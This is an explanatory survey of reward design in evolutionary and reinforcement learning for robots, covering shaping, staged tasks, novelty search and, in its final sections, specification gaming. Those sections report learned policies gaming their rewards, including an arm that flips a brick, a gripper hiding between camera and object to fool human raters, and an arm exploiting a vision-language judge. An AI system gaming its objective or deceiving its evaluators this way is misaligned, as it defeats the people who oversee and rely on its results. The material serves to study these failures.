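Since the order of the policies doesn't change, any benefit must come from the robot receiving useful rewards earlier. The ideal potential is the best return the robot can get from each state under the original reward. With that potential, the best action in any state has an expected shaped reward of zero and every worse action has a negative one, so a robot that looked only one step ahead would choose correctly. A designer who knew these values wouldn't need to run a search, but a rough estimate can help.

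Ng, Harada and Russell tested such estimates on a simple grid. The learner lost 1 point per step, and each move went in the intended direction 80 per cent of the time and in a random direction otherwise. They estimated a square's value as minus its distance from the goal divided by 0.8 and used this as its potential, so a square 8 moves away had a potential of −10. In a harder version, the learner had to collect four flags in order before going to the goal, and the potential rose with each flag. The tests suggested that even rough potentials are useful.

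Many algorithms keep a table of estimated values for each action in each state. In *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, Wiewiora later proved that a learner with potential-based rewards makes the same updates as one that receives no extra reward but has the potentials built into its starting estimates. Potential-based shaping therefore amounts to giving the learner an initial guess, which it has to correct through experience if the guess is bad.

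Other kinds of extra reward can be harmless in a particular task, and *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) identifies all the changes that preserve the best policies in a given task. But a designer who doesn't know the task that well needs a form that is safe in every task. For the undiscounted case, lecture slides from Brown University (2024) suggest checking that the extra rewards around any closed loop of states add up to zero, which the bicycle's rewards don't do over a lap.

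### Why potentials don't help whole-episode search

An evolutionary algorithm receives one total per episode, so the timing of rewards within the episode doesn't affect the search. When every episode starts in the same state s₀, potential-based shaping adds γ^TΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀) to the total. If the final potential is zero, this adds the same amount, −Φ(s₀), to every policy's total.

In the table, only the robot that reached the goal ended its episode at a potential of zero, while the other two ended at −10. If the designer sets the potential to zero at the end of every episode, the last column becomes 110, 10 and 10, which is 10 more than the task reward in each case. Policies that all scored 0 would now all score 10, and selection would still have no basis for preferring one over another. If starting positions vary, the amount added varies too, but that only adds noise to the comparison.

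The designer could instead leave the final potential at minus the remaining distance. Policies that end closer to the goal then score higher, which gives the search something to select. But this is ordinary partial credit, and it can change the ranking. Suppose one policy reaches the goal in half its episodes and ends the rest back at the start, 10 steps away, so its average final potential is −5. Another policy always stops 1 step short, so its final potential is −1. If reaching the goal is worth R points and there is no discounting, the policies score R/2 − 5 and −1, leaving out a constant that is the same for both. The policy that never reaches the goal ranks higher whenever R is less than 8.

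Discounting also makes the final potential count for less in longer episodes. At γ = 0.99, the final potential counts for 61 per cent of its value after 50 steps and almost nothing after 1,600. If it is negative, the search favours longer episodes. If it is positive (the distance already covered, for example), the robot can gain by ending the episode early, perhaps by falling over.

### Potential-based shaping on a humanoid

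Jeon, Heim and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion*, tested potentials on a much harder problem than a grid. They used reinforcement learning to train a simulated humanoid with ten controlled leg joints to run at commanded speeds. The basic reward covered speed, smoothness, effort, joint limits and falling. They added three shaping terms for keeping the torso upright, keeping the body at a height of 0.6 metres and holding the legs symmetrically. In one version the robot earned these rewards at every step for good posture, and in another it earned them only for improving its posture. They trained these two versions and one without shaping ten times each, then compared all three on the basic reward alone.

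All three versions learned to run about equally well. Potential-based shaping was slightly faster and scored slightly higher at the end. Its variance between runs was 0.95, compared with 1.91 for ordinary shaping and 2.03 for no shaping. Jeon and colleagues also found it much less sensitive to the choice of weights, which they consider its main benefit. Ordinary shaping ended with a slightly lower basic reward than no shaping, probably because the robot tracked speed less closely in order to hold a good posture.

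Without shaping, the robots tended to run with their legs turned inwards. This may have kept them from falling early in training, but it was a disadvantage in fast turns. Both kinds of shaping corrected it. In theory, potential-based shaping shouldn't change which policy is best, but none of these searches was certain to find that policy, so the added terms can still affect which of many imperfect gaits a search produces.

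Jeon and colleagues also had to depart from the theory. They trained with a discount factor of 0.99, but learning was unstable when they used the same factor in the shaping terms. One possible reason is that the robot can lose points for an improvement. If its posture score rises from 0.990 to 0.995, the shaping reward is 0.99 × 0.995 − 0.990, or about −0.005. They therefore set the discount factor to 1 in the shaping terms only, which makes the shaping reward positive whenever the posture improves.

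This breaks the guarantee, but only slightly. Over a long episode discounted at 0.99, the altered terms add up to a constant plus an ordinary posture reward with about 1 per cent of the weight. The ordinary reward for staying upright had a weight of 5 and the potential-based one a weight of 1, so the potential-based term had roughly 500 times less influence on which policy was best. That may be why its exact weight mattered so little.

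Results with other rewards are mixed. *MAPL* (2026), a method that learns rewards for walking robots from preferences, uses potential-based shaping among other techniques to speed up training. When the experimenters added shaping to two competing kinds of reward, training often became unstable or stopped improving early. They blame the quality of those rewards, but the comparison was meant to promote their own method and doesn't isolate the cause. The proof for shaping covers only which policy is best, and doesn't guarantee that a search will reach that policy smoothly.

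### Changing the task in stages

Another remedy is to start with a task that random policies can sometimes do, then switch to the real one. If the final stage uses the original objective unchanged, the earlier stages are process helpers. They affect which policies the search starts the real task with, but not how the objective ranks policies.

The designer can split the objective into stages. Matteini describes an experiment by Rossi and Eiben in which 12 robots with different bodies had to learn to move, turn towards a moving target and avoid obstacles. All 12 reached a good level of fitness sooner when they learned these skills one after another than when they learned them all at once.

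The order of the stages can matter. In an experiment by Nicolay and colleagues, which Matteini also describes, a simulated robot had to climb to the top of an arena while avoiding rough ground laid out like a maze. These requirements conflicted because the direct way up could cross rough ground. The experimenters trained some robots on both requirements from the start, and others on one before adding the second. Starting with one could give better results than starting with both, but only if it was the harder one. This seems to contradict the usual advice to start with something easy. However, neither requirement was necessarily out of reach for a random policy, so the result may have more to do with conflicting objectives than with the bootstrap problem.

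Designers can also keep the objective and change the environment. Gomez and Miikkulainen evolved predators to catch a fast-moving prey, but the search stalled at low fitness. They then set up eight stages, beginning with a prey that didn't move and ending with the original one. Fitness dropped and then recovered after each change of stage, and the final predators scored well on the original task.

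Haith and colleagues gradually raised the prey's speed and its starting distance from the predator. According to Matteini, this made learning faster and steadier than training on the full task. Haith's group also tried setting the difficulty automatically, by making each task worth less as more predators learned to solve it. That took more generations than their hand-tuned schedule but worked much better than starting with the full task.

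Choosing an easier first stage can be difficult. In *Application of an Incremental Evolution Technique to Spacecraft Design Optimization*, Fukunaga tested what makes a first stage useful. The experiment evolved the length and diameter of a probe meant to bury itself in Martian soil, rather than a robot controller. Because the design had only two parameters, Fukunaga could plot the whole objective function. A design's fitness was the depth it reached divided by its length. Designs that bounced off the ground scored zero, and designs that were impossible to build scored a negative number.

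Each search had a population of 50 and ran for 100 generations. The target soil had a softness of 7. Fukunaga used soil with a softness between 3 (very hard) and 14 (soft) for the first 30 generations, then the target soil for the other 70. Over 30 runs of each version, starting with the softest soil gave significantly better designs than using the target soil throughout, while starting with the hardest soil gave significantly worse ones. The differences were modest in absolute terms, with the plotted averages for all versions between 0.35 and 0.42.

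The plots suggest why this happened. In soft soil, every buildable design also penetrated the ground, so the search encountered no zero scores. In harder soil, designs that scored zero were scattered among the good ones. The best designs were in roughly the same place whatever the soil, about 0.5 feet long and 0.5 inches across. Fukunaga concluded that a first stage should be easier to search than the real task and should have its best solutions in nearly the same place. A task that seems easier to a person may not meet one or both of these conditions.

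Heim and colleagues found something similar when they changed the body of their hopping leg. The full robot weighed 600 grams, including a weight that stood in for its batteries and electronics. Removing part or all of this load enlarged the region that earned a reward:

| Body weight | Share of settings that earned any reward |
|---|---|
| 415 g | 46% |
| 505 g | 25% |
| 600 g | 20% |

The best setting for the lightest leg was just inside the rewarded region for the full-weight leg, so a search that hadn't quite finished at the lightest weight could end up back in the flat region when the full weight was restored. The intermediate weight solved this because its rewarded region extended well beyond the lightest leg's best setting. Successful searches went through all three weights, typically in about ten minutes, and the best reached 0.35 metres per second.

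Heim and colleagues used only three weights because changing a physical robot takes work. In a simulator, the designer can avoid large jumps between stages by changing the mass or gravity slightly after every generation. Randløv had already tried changing the physics gradually in simulation in *Shaping in Reinforcement Learning by Changing the Physics of the Problem* (2000). The designer still has to decide how fast to make the changes. Heim and colleagues judged when to switch with the help of maps of the rewards, which few designers will have.

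Designers can also combine changes to the body with changes to the environment. Josh Bongard evolved legged robots to walk towards a light, which took about 30 hours of processor time when he started with the full task. He then varied the light's position in stages and started with legless robots that gained legs as the search went on. The best sequence changed the body first and reached good fitness in less than 10 hours, according to Matteini. Auerbach and Bongard (2011), in *Evolving Monolithic Robot Controllers through Incremental Shaping*, say that staged environments can also make it possible to evolve controllers for otherwise infeasible tasks.

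### Adding a second objective

Staging requires the designer to decide when to move to the next stage. Keeping an extra objective alongside the main one avoids that decision. Trianni and López-Ibáñez tested this approach on a task in which robots could score only by cooperating.

In one experiment, 6 simulated robots moved around a circular arena with a radius of 6 metres and 18 lit beacons. A beacon switched off when two robots, or three in another version of the task, were within 25 centimetres of it at the same time. The main objective was the fraction of beacons switched off by the end of the trial, so a group that never cooperated scored zero, however sensibly its robots moved. Robots that each stop at the first beacon they find and wait there may never meet, because there are three times as many beacons as robots.

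With two robots per beacon, several searches scored zero for many generations, but random changes eventually produced a group that switched off a beacon, and fitness then rose quickly. With three robots per beacon, most searches stayed at or near zero, and only a minority found a workable strategy.

Trianni and López-Ibáñez then added a second objective, the average fraction of beacons each robot visited. A robot could raise this score without help from others. While no group switched off any beacons, selection depended entirely on visits, which made it more likely that three robots would meet at a beacon by chance. Once three did, the search could also select for cooperation.

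With three robots per beacon, every search that used both objectives found good controllers. With two robots per beacon, the second objective made no substantial difference to how many beacons the best groups switched off. The second objective helped only when random change was too slow to get the search started, and it did no harm otherwise.

The two objectives also conflict, because a robot that is always visiting new beacons doesn't wait for the others. If the designer had added them together, the visits might have outweighed the beacons switched off. Suppose one group roams constantly, with each robot visiting 12 of the 18 beacons, and switches off only 1. In another group, each robot visits 6 and waits at them, and the group switches off 5. With equal weights, the roaming group scores 0.36 and the waiting group 0.31. When the objectives are separate, neither group dominates the other,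 so both can stay in the population. The designer can then choose between the finished controllers by counting only the beacons switched off. This makes the visits a process helper, whereas in the weighted sum they would be a goal refiner.

In this experiment, however, Trianni and López-Ibáñez compared two separate objectives with the main objective alone, not with the weighted sum, so the improvement may have come mostly from counting visits at all. A small weight on visits, or a first stage that rewarded only visits, might also have got the search started.

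## When a rising score leads away from the solution

In the beacon experiment, searches stalled because nearly every group of robots scored zero. A search can also stall when scores differ widely, if the policies with better scores are further from the solution than those with worse ones, a problem researchers call deception.

Suppose a robot in a maze starts 6 metres from a goal, and its score is 10 minus the straight-line distance left at the end of the trial. One corridor ends at a wall 1 metre short of the goal. The only route to the goal first leads away from it, to a bend 7 metres from the goal. A robot in the dead end scores 9, one that never moves scores 4, and one that reaches the bend scores 3. Selection keeps the robots in the dead end and discards the one at the bend, even though it is on the right route.

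Partial credit, one remedy for the bootstrap problem, doesn't help here because it draws the robots into the dead end. Running more generations would mostly put more robots there. The designer could set staged objectives along the route to the solution, but would have to know the route first. Lehman and Stanley (2011) argue in *Abandoning Objectives* that for ambitious goals, nobody may be able to identify the intermediate steps in advance.

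They use "deceptive" for any problem that a reasonable evolutionary algorithm fails to solve in a reasonable time, which would include the bootstrap problem. *Evolution of Swarm Robotics Systems with Novelty Search* (Gomes, Urbano and Christensen, 2013) treats deception and the bootstrap problem as separate.

### Novelty search

Lehman and Stanley's remedy is novelty search, which selects for new behaviour instead of progress towards the goal. It works like this:

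1. Run a policy for one episode and describe its behaviour with a few numbers. In the maze, these are the coordinates of the place where the robot ended up.
2. Compare this description with those of the current population and of an archive of earlier policies, and find the k most similar ones.
3. Compute the policy's novelty, ρ, as the average distance to those k neighbours: ρ(x) = (1/k) Σ dist(x, μᵢ), where x is the new description and μᵢ is its i-th nearest neighbour.
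4. If ρ is above a threshold, add the description to the archive.
5. Choose the policies with the highest ρ as parents, and repeat.

The program also checks whether any robot has reached the goal, but only to decide when to stop.

In the example, suppose all the earlier robots finished near the start or in the dead end. Another robot that finishes in the dead end might be 0.1 metres from its nearest neighbours, so its novelty is 0.1. If the bend is 3 metres from any earlier finishing point, the first robot to finish there has a novelty of 3 and becomes a parent. After several robots have finished at the bend, finishing there no longer scores well, and robots that go further along the route have the advantage. The archive discourages the population from returning to places it has already explored.

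### The maze and biped experiments

Lehman and Stanley tested novelty search on a simulated robot with six distance sensors and four sensors showing the direction of the goal. They evolved its controllers with NEAT, varying only the score used for selection: closeness to the goal, novelty, or a random number. Each run in the enclosed mazes lasted up to 250,000 trials. The table shows how many runs produced a robot that reached the goal.

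| Maze | Closeness to goal | Novelty | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 40 of 40 | 40 of 40 | 21 of 40 |
| Hard | 3 of 40 | 39 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| Hard, with two walls removed | 2 of 100 | 5 of 100 | not tested |

Rewarding closeness to the goal helped in the medium maze, though it took an average of 56,334 trials to find a solution, compared with 18,274 for rewarding novelty. In the hard maze, it was no better than a random score. (The paper reports three successes in one passage and four in a later one, but the conclusion is the same either way.) The same formula can therefore be helpful in one environment and deceptive in another.

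When Lehman and Stanley removed two walls from the maze, novelty search did badly because robots could leave and keep finding new places to stop in the empty space outside. The difference between five and two successes in 100 runs is not statistically reliable. Novelty search seems to need an environment that limits how many different things a robot can do.

NEAT protects unusual neural networks from being eliminated too soon, but this didn't prevent the failures in the hard maze. Two very different networks can drive a robot into the same dead end. *Encouraging Behavioral Diversity in Evolutionary Robotics* therefore recommends rewarding differences in what robots do instead of differences in their controllers. This also avoids the need to measure how different two network structures are.

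Lehman and Stanley repeated the comparison on a simulated two-legged robot that could sense only whether each foot was touching the ground. The ordinary objective was the squared distance from the starting point, measured after 15 seconds or when the robot fell. This objective can mislead the search because a robot that throws itself forward scores better than one that starts to step rhythmically but immediately falls. For novelty search, they described each gait by the position of the robot's centre of mass at every second. A new way of falling counted as novel, but once the search had found the easy ways to fall, staying up longer was one of the few ways left to produce a new gait.

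Over 50 runs of each method, the best controllers walked an average of 4.04 metres with novelty search and 2.88 metres with the distance score. The longest walks were 13.7 and 6.8 metres, respectively. More than 40 per cent of the runs that selected for distance ended with a robot that took fewer than four steps.

These walks are short, and Lehman and Stanley deliberately left out common aids such as enforcing a symmetrical gait. The experiment shows that distance alone can be a poor guide, not that novelty search would beat a carefully designed reward like the one Seo and colleagues used for humanoids. In *Measuring NEAT Performance on a Variably Deceptive Bipedal Walking Task*, a small project inspired by the paper, NEAT with an ordinary objective instead beat novelty search by a wide margin in every experiment. Its author says the results are not entirely consistent, so this is weak evidence,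 but novelty search's advantage in bipedal walking may depend on details of the set-up.

### Combining diversity with the task objective

Novelty search does not select for improvements to a solution after finding it. A robot that walks 5 metres smoothly has no advantage over one that staggers the same distance along a less familiar path. Lehman and Stanley suggest using novelty search to find a rough solution and an ordinary objective to refine it, or selecting for both at once.

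Mouret and Doncieux (2009) selected for task performance and behavioural diversity as separate objectives in a Pareto method. A policy can then survive by performing well or by behaving unusually. On a robot that had to seek out lights, this gave similar results to a method with several subgoals but needed less direction from the designer. According to Lehman and Stanley, Mouret also repeated their maze experiment with a different evolutionary algorithm. Selecting for novelty alone reached the goal fastest, while selecting for both novelty and closeness to the goal produced more exact solutions.

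Another approach is to keep many kinds of policy and improve each kind separately. MAP-Elites (Mouret and Clune, 2015) divides the possible policy descriptions into a grid and stores the best policy found for each cell. A new policy competes only with the one already in its cell, so a slow hopping gait doesn't have to outscore a fast trot. *Behavioral Repertoire Learning in Robotics* (Cully and Mouret, 2013) describes a single run that produced a set of controllers that could take a robot to every point within its reach.

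This variety doesn't always improve the best policy found. In *Evolutionary Brain-Body Co-Optimization Consistently Fails to Select for Morphological Potential*, Mertan and Cheney (2025) used MAP-Elites to evolve the bodies and controllers of small soft robots. It sorted the robots into 28 cells by how many blocks in their bodies could move themselves and how many couldn't. MAP-Elites found a near-optimal robot in 22 of 100 runs, compared with 17 for a method without a grid, but the two methods' overall scores were statistically indistinguishable. Because the cells described bodies and not movements, this is only an indirect test of behavioural diversity.

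### Sharing a charging station

Gomes and colleagues tested novelty search on a task in which partial credit itself caused the deception. Five simulated robots with identical controllers had to share one charging station for 250 seconds. Only about 1 per cent of random controllers kept even one robot alive to the end in any of ten trials. To give the search something to select, the objective included the robots' average energy as well as the number of survivors:

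F = 0.9 × (fraction of robots surviving) + 0.1 × (average energy, as a fraction of a full battery)

A full battery held 1,000 units. A robot used 5 units a second standing still and 10 driving at full speed, so without recharging it would last 200 or 100 seconds respectively. The energy term averaged 0.04 over the whole trial for a group that stood still and 0.02 for one that drove at full speed without finding the charger. The first way most controllers could raise their score was therefore to slow down, which made them less likely to find the charger.

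Some searches got past this stage and then settled on a controller that made the first robot to find the charger stay there while the other four ran out of power. One surviving robot gives a score of 0.18. A controller that makes this robot leave risks that score and gains nothing unless another robot arrives and they take turns charging.

Of the 30 runs that selected for F, 10 came close to the maximum score and 10 never found a controller that reliably kept even one robot alive. Novelty search consistently found controllers that kept four or five robots alive. It described each group of robots by the fraction that survived and the average energy of those still running.

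When Gomes and colleagues added average speed and average distance from the charger to the two-number description, the results became significantly worse. The search could keep producing new combinations of speed and distance with groups in which every robot died. They fixed this by adding the objective back, either by giving it 25 per cent of the weight in a sum with novelty or by requiring a minimum score that rose during the search. Both methods scored significantly higher than novelty alone with the four-number description, and about the same with the two-number one.

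They also tried an easier task, gathering seven robots in one place. Selecting for the objective worked reliably, and novelty search with its most detailed description did about as well. Novelty search also found strategies that objective-based search missed, such as driving to the walls and following them until the robots met. A controller that has learned only the first half of this strategy leaves the robots scattered and scores badly. Both tasks were only simulated, with sensors that didn't match any particular hardware, so the experiments don't show whether these controllers would work on physical robots.

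### The knowledge hidden in the description

The charging experiment supports the main objection to novelty search, which is that the designer still has to decide what counts as a difference. Delarboulas, Schoenauer and Sebag (2010), in *Open-Ended Evolutionary Robotics*, point out that measures of behavioural distance usually rest on prior knowledge. Describing a maze robot by its final position, for example, assumes that only where it stops matters. In the charging task, the description that worked best used almost the same two quantities as the objective, so the designer may simply have moved knowledge of the task from the score into the description.

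Gomes and colleagues reply that a description requires less knowledge than a shaped objective. The designer needs to know which features of behaviour matter, but not how each one affects success or in what order the robot should acquire them. Someone who doesn't know the way through a maze can still guess that position is important.

Lehman and Stanley's further tests suggest that the description of a robot's behavior doesn't have to be precise. They divided the hard maze into a grid and treated all robots that finished in the same square as identical. Even with only four squares, the search solved the maze consistently. The worst grid, with 16 squares, took about three times as many trials as using exact positions. At the other extreme, recording the robot's position 200 times per trial caused no significant loss of performance.

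It mattered more which behaviours the description treated as the same. When Lehman and Stanley described each robot only by its distance from the goal, novelty search solved the hard maze in 11 of 40 runs. With that description, robots that finish equally far from the goal look identical, even if they are on opposite sides of a wall, so a robot on the right route may not count as new.

Other researchers have tried to remove the need to choose a behaviour measure. *Behavioral diversity measures for Evolutionary Robotics* compares robots using only their sensor readings and motor commands, which are available in any task. *Behavioral Diversity with Multiple Behavioral Distances* suggests using every plausible measure, either averaging them or switching between them at random during the search. Gomes and colleagues caution that general-purpose descriptions usually allow a vast range of behaviours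 with little connection to the goal, so designers tend to combine them with an ordinary objective.

Delarboulas and colleagues scored each robot by how varied its own experience was, rather than by its distance from other robots. They grouped similar sensor and motor readings into states and calculated the entropy, −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ, where pᵢ is the share of time the robot spent in state i. A robot that stays in one state scores 0, and one that divides its time equally among four states scores 1.39. In 11 runs on Lehman and Stanley's medium maze, the 100 best controllers visited 13 per cent of the maze at least ten times with this measure and 21 per cent with novelty search. When every controller produced during the search was counted, the figures were 55 per cent with the entropy measure and 49 per cent with novelty search.

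The entropy measure can also fail. A robot can score well by moving around in front of a wall, and in an empty space the measure doesn't reward exploration because the sensor readings never change. A designer can run novelty search without knowing how to solve the task, but choosing a useful description of the robot's behavior often requires some knowledge of the task.

### Robot bodies discarded too early

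Mertan and Cheney found a related failure when a search changes a robot's body as well as its controller. Their soft robots were made of up to nine blocks on a 3-by-3 grid and had to move quickly across flat ground. They estimated how well each of the 1,305,840 possible bodies with at least three self-moving blocks could perform by evolving a controller for it, using 20 controllers over 300 generations.

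They then ran three algorithms 100 times each, evolving bodies and controllers together for 10,000 generations. They counted a result as near-optimal if its score was in the top 30 per cent of the range between the worst and best scores. The algorithms reached this level in 17, 22 and 13 runs respectively. Many of the other runs ended with a body that the search could have improved by changing a single block.

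Each new body inherited a controller adapted to its parent's body, so a robot with a promising new body often moved badly at first, and selection eliminated it before its controller could adapt. Among the best bodies, early scores had almost no correlation with final ones. When Mertan and Cheney instead gave the search each body's estimated potential, it consistently found near-optimal bodies with a smaller population and a tenth as many generations.

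As in the maze, selection favoured robots that scored well now over robots that were closer to a better solution. If each combination of body and controller counts as one candidate, the search was probably stuck at an ordinary local optimum. But here the objective ranked the bodies usefully once each had a well-trained controller, whereas in the maze, rewarding closeness to the goal would still favour the dead end however well the robot drove. The designer can therefore keep the objective and train each new controller for longer before comparing bodies, though this requires more simulation. One of the three algorithms already gave new bodies some protection from selection. It had the fewest near-optimal runs, although it also found the best robot overall.

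Completely separating the search for a body from the search for a controller may also make good controllers harder to find. Mertan and Cheney took the five best bodies and evolved new controllers for them from scratch, ten times each. For two of the five, they estimated that such a run had a less than 1 per cent chance of matching the controller found while the body was also changing. They suspect that adapting to a series of different bodies had helped those controllers avoid dead ends. They don't consider this proven, because the controllers they were trying to match were the best from 300 longer searches.

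## Finding behaviour that scores well and is wrong

A robot stuck in a dead end scores lower than it would have by reaching the goal, so its score shows the failure. A policy that scores well without doing the job is harder to notice. Researchers call this exploiting the objective, reward hacking or specification gaming. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) define it in *Specification gaming* as behaviour that meets the wording of an objective but not its purpose. They had collected about 60 examples by then.

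Optimisation tends to find such policies because it keeps whatever scores highest, regardless of why. Suppose a function scores 990 of 1,000 policies accurately, none above 60 points, but gives 90 points to the other 10, which do nothing useful. A designer who tries a few random policies will probably conclude that the function works, but a search that keeps the best of the 1,000 will always pick one of the useless 10. Krakovna and colleagues add that a weak algorithm may never find an intricate exploit that a strong one finds, so a function can stop working when the designer improves the search.

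Some robots exploit faults in the physics engine, but the robot cases below would happen even in a perfect simulator. These cases have three main causes: the program measures a quantity at the wrong point, the objective function leaves out an outcome, or something fools the sensor or person that supplies the score.

### The brick-stacking arm

Popov, Heess and colleagues (2017), in *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, trained a simulated arm with six joints and three fingers to pick up a Lego Duplo brick and stack it on another. An episode lasted 150 steps, or 7.5 seconds. Random movements practically never produced a stack, so they gave partial credit at each step:

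| Condition | Reward per step |
|---|---|
| Fingers around the first brick | 0.125 |
| First brick at least 3 cm above the table | 0.25 |
| Bricks stacked | 1 |

They also tried adding two smooth terms, one for moving the fingers towards the first brick and another, which rose from 0.25 to 0.5, for carrying that brick towards the second.

Popov and colleagues assumed that a brick could be 3 cm above the table only if the arm was holding it. While they were designing the reward, however, the arm learned to flip the brick over. The program wrongly measured height from the brick's underside, which ends up on top when the brick is upside down.

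In a comment on *Specification gaming*, Krakovna explained that the arm received a fixed reward once the brick's underside was more than 3 cm up. Stacking the brick upside down would have earned the same reward, but flipping it was easier. Some accounts suggest instead that the reward rose with the height of the underside.

With the rewards in the table, an arm that flips the brick at step 20 and does nothing else collects 130 × 0.25 = 32.5 points. One that finishes the stack at step 50 collects at least 100. Stacking therefore scores higher, so a designer who compared the two returns would find nothing wrong. The arm learned to flip because it could get the grasping reward that way without first learning to grasp.

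In another failure, the arm sometimes kept hold of the brick because letting go ended the grasping reward before the stacking reward began. With the smooth terms, an arm holding the brick just above its target earns nearly 0.5 per step. After letting go, it earns 1 per step if the bricks lock together and roughly 0 if they don't. So letting go is worthwhile only if it succeeds at least half the time, and an arm that is still learning will usually do worse than that.

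The arm learned the full task with the finished reward and some episodes that began with the brick already in the gripper. Popov and colleagues also trained it without partial credit, by starting episodes at random points along the movements of a controller that could already stack and rewarding only a finished stack. The arm learned reliably within 1 million steps. This method removed the faulty height measurement and the grasping term, but it required a working controller or a human demonstrator.

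### Outcomes the function leaves out

The same arm sometimes gripped the brick in a way that made stacking impossible, because the grasping term gave the same reward to any grip that lifted the brick. Similarly, the two-legged walker dragged its torso along the ground because its reward measured only speed.

Leaving an outcome out of the reward sometimes only makes the behaviour unattractive. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) gives a reward function that OpenAI researchers took two hours to write for a simulated one-legged robot doing backflips. The function multiplies backward rotation by a factor that increases slightly with height and two other quantities. The robot flipped, but much less elegantly than one trained on people's judgments of video clips, where people could mark down an ugly flip without defining what made it ugly.

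### Judges that can be fooled

The method behind the more elegant backflip comes from Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. People watched pairs of clips, each one or two seconds long, and chose the better one. A neural network then learned to assign rewards that predicted their choices:

P(first clip preferred) = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂))

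where R₁ and R₂ are the total predicted rewards of the two clips. With totals of 2 and 1, the predicted chance that a person prefers the first clip is 73 per cent. The policy is trained to maximise the predicted reward.

OpenAI describes a robot that was supposed to grasp an object but instead put its gripper between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. People who were fooled preferred clips of this behaviour, and their choices trained the network to reward it. OpenAI fixed the problem by adding thick white lines to the picture, which made depth easier to judge. A simple test for contact would also have exposed the trick, because the simulator had the exact positions of the gripper and the object.

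A learned judge can also fail when people's choices are sound but cover too few behaviours. When Christiano and colleagues collected comparisons only at the start of training, the network learned only part of the true reward. In the video game Pong, this sometimes produced a player that avoided losing points but never tried to win any, so rallies went on for a long time. Collecting comparisons throughout training gives people a chance to rank new bad behaviour lower as it appears.

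Many designers now replace the human judge with a vision-language model, a neural network that takes in images and text. Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues (2026) used one in *From Demonstrations to Rewards* to decide whether a simulated arm had fitted a nut onto a peg. The model often reported success too early, for instance while the arm was still picking up the nut. Over five training runs the predicted reward rose, but the arm never completed the task.

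False positives do the most harm when real successes are rare. Suppose an untrained policy succeeds in 1 per cent of episodes and the judge wrongly approves 5 per cent of the failures. About 83 per cent of the rewarded episodes are then failures, so training mostly reinforces the wrong behaviour, even though the judge labels about 95 per cent of episodes correctly.

### The wrong drawer

A plot of real successes would have revealed the problem in the nut experiment. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CriticHack*, describe a problem that such a plot misses. They trained a simulated arm to open the middle drawer of a cabinet, using Robometer, a reward model that estimates the chance of success from eight video frames. For comparison, they trained other policies on the simulator's record of whether the drawer had opened. They then ran the policies on a physical arm without further training.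 The table gives the percentage of trials with each outcome. The wrong-drawer columns count only trials in which the arm failed to open the middle drawer.

| Training reward | Middle drawer, simulated | Wrong drawer, simulated | Middle drawer, physical | Wrong drawer, physical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (initial policy) | 17.2 | 14.1 | 10.8 | 8.3 |
| Robometer | 27.4 | 25.0 | 17.5 | 24.2 |
| Simulator's record | 31.1 | 15.7 | 20.0 | 10.0 |

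Training with Robometer made the arm better at the task but also much more likely to open the wrong drawer. On the physical arm, the rate of wrong-drawer trials was 14.2 percentage points higher with Robometer than with the other reward. Each rate comes from 120 trials, so the 95 per cent interval for the difference is wide, from about 4 to 25 points.

Robometer had also passed an accuracy check. If one success and one failure are picked at random from the initial policy's episodes, Robometer scores the success higher 85 per cent of the time. If the failure involved the wrong drawer, this falls to 54 per cent, barely better than chance. The average hides this weakness because most failures involved no drawer opening and were easy to recognise. The published figures imply that Robometer scores successes above those failures about 91 per cent of the time.

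Luo and colleagues explain the result with a formula for training that limits how far a policy can move from its starting point. The new share of an outcome is proportional to

old share × exp(r/β)

where r is the outcome's score and β controls how strongly training favours high scores. Suppose successes and wrong-drawer failures both score 0.8, other failures score 0.2, and β is set so that this gap of 0.6 doubles an outcome's weight. Starting shares of 17, 14 and 69 per cent become 26, 21 and 53 per cent. Both kinds of drawer opening become more common at the expense of episodes in which the arm achieves nothing. The judge doesn't have to prefer the wrong drawer for this to happen.

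In simulation, Luo and colleagues re-rendered each episode's images with every object not named in the instruction returned to its original place, so that opening the wrong drawer no longer looked like progress. With this change, success rose by 14.1 points, while wrong-drawer failures rose by only 1.9 points.

*Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) reports that such judges can give the same trajectory contradictory rewards when the instruction is paraphrased. A designer can test for this by scoring a few saved episodes under several wordings of the instruction.

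### Faulty objectives written on purpose

Lists of accidents don't show how often a faulty function does harm, because nobody collects the harmless cases. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) pairs nine deliberately faulty proxies with known true rewards. It uses four simulated environments: road traffic with some self-driving cars, a government's response to COVID, insulin doses for a patient with diabetes, and the Atari game Riverraid. It sorts the faults into three kinds.

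| Kind of fault | Example from the traffic task | Proxies tested | True reward fell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misweighting: the right outcomes with the wrong weights | Too small a penalty for changing lanes | 4 | 1 |
| Ontological: a different measure of the same idea | Average speed instead of commuting time | 4 | 3 |
| Scope: the right measure over too small an area | Speed measured only near a junction | 1 | 1 |

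In nine hand-made examples, replacing one measure with another did more harm than getting the weights wrong. Nine examples are too few to establish a general rule, and they don't show how often ordinary designs fail.

In one traffic task, a self-driving car had to join a busy highway from a side road. The true reward favoured short commutes, and the proxy was the average speed of all the cars. Small neural networks learned to merge, which slowed the highway slightly. Larger networks kept the car stopped on the side road.

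A made-up example shows why keeping a car from merging scores well. Suppose 20 cars are on the highway and one is waiting to join. If it merges, all 21 travel at 18 metres per second. If it stays put, the other 20 can drive at 20 metres per second, and the average speed, which is the proxy reward, rises from 18 to 19. The true reward gets worse because the average commute is longer. On a 1-kilometre trip, it rises from 56 seconds with merging to 62 seconds without, counting the stationary car's commute as the full 300 seconds of the trial.

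Pan and colleagues mainly varied the size of the network, by a factor of 100 to 10,000 depending on the environment. Larger networks tended to score higher on the proxy and lower on the true reward. In four of the five cases where the true reward fell, it dropped suddenly at a certain size as the policy switched to a different strategy. A designer who tested only small networks would have seen no sign of the drop.

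Other ways of making the agent more capable had similar effects. Longer training on Riverraid first raised the true reward and then lowered it. Finer control over the cars' acceleration left the proxy score about the same but lowered the true reward. More COVID testing, which gave the policy better information, tended to lower the true reward slightly.

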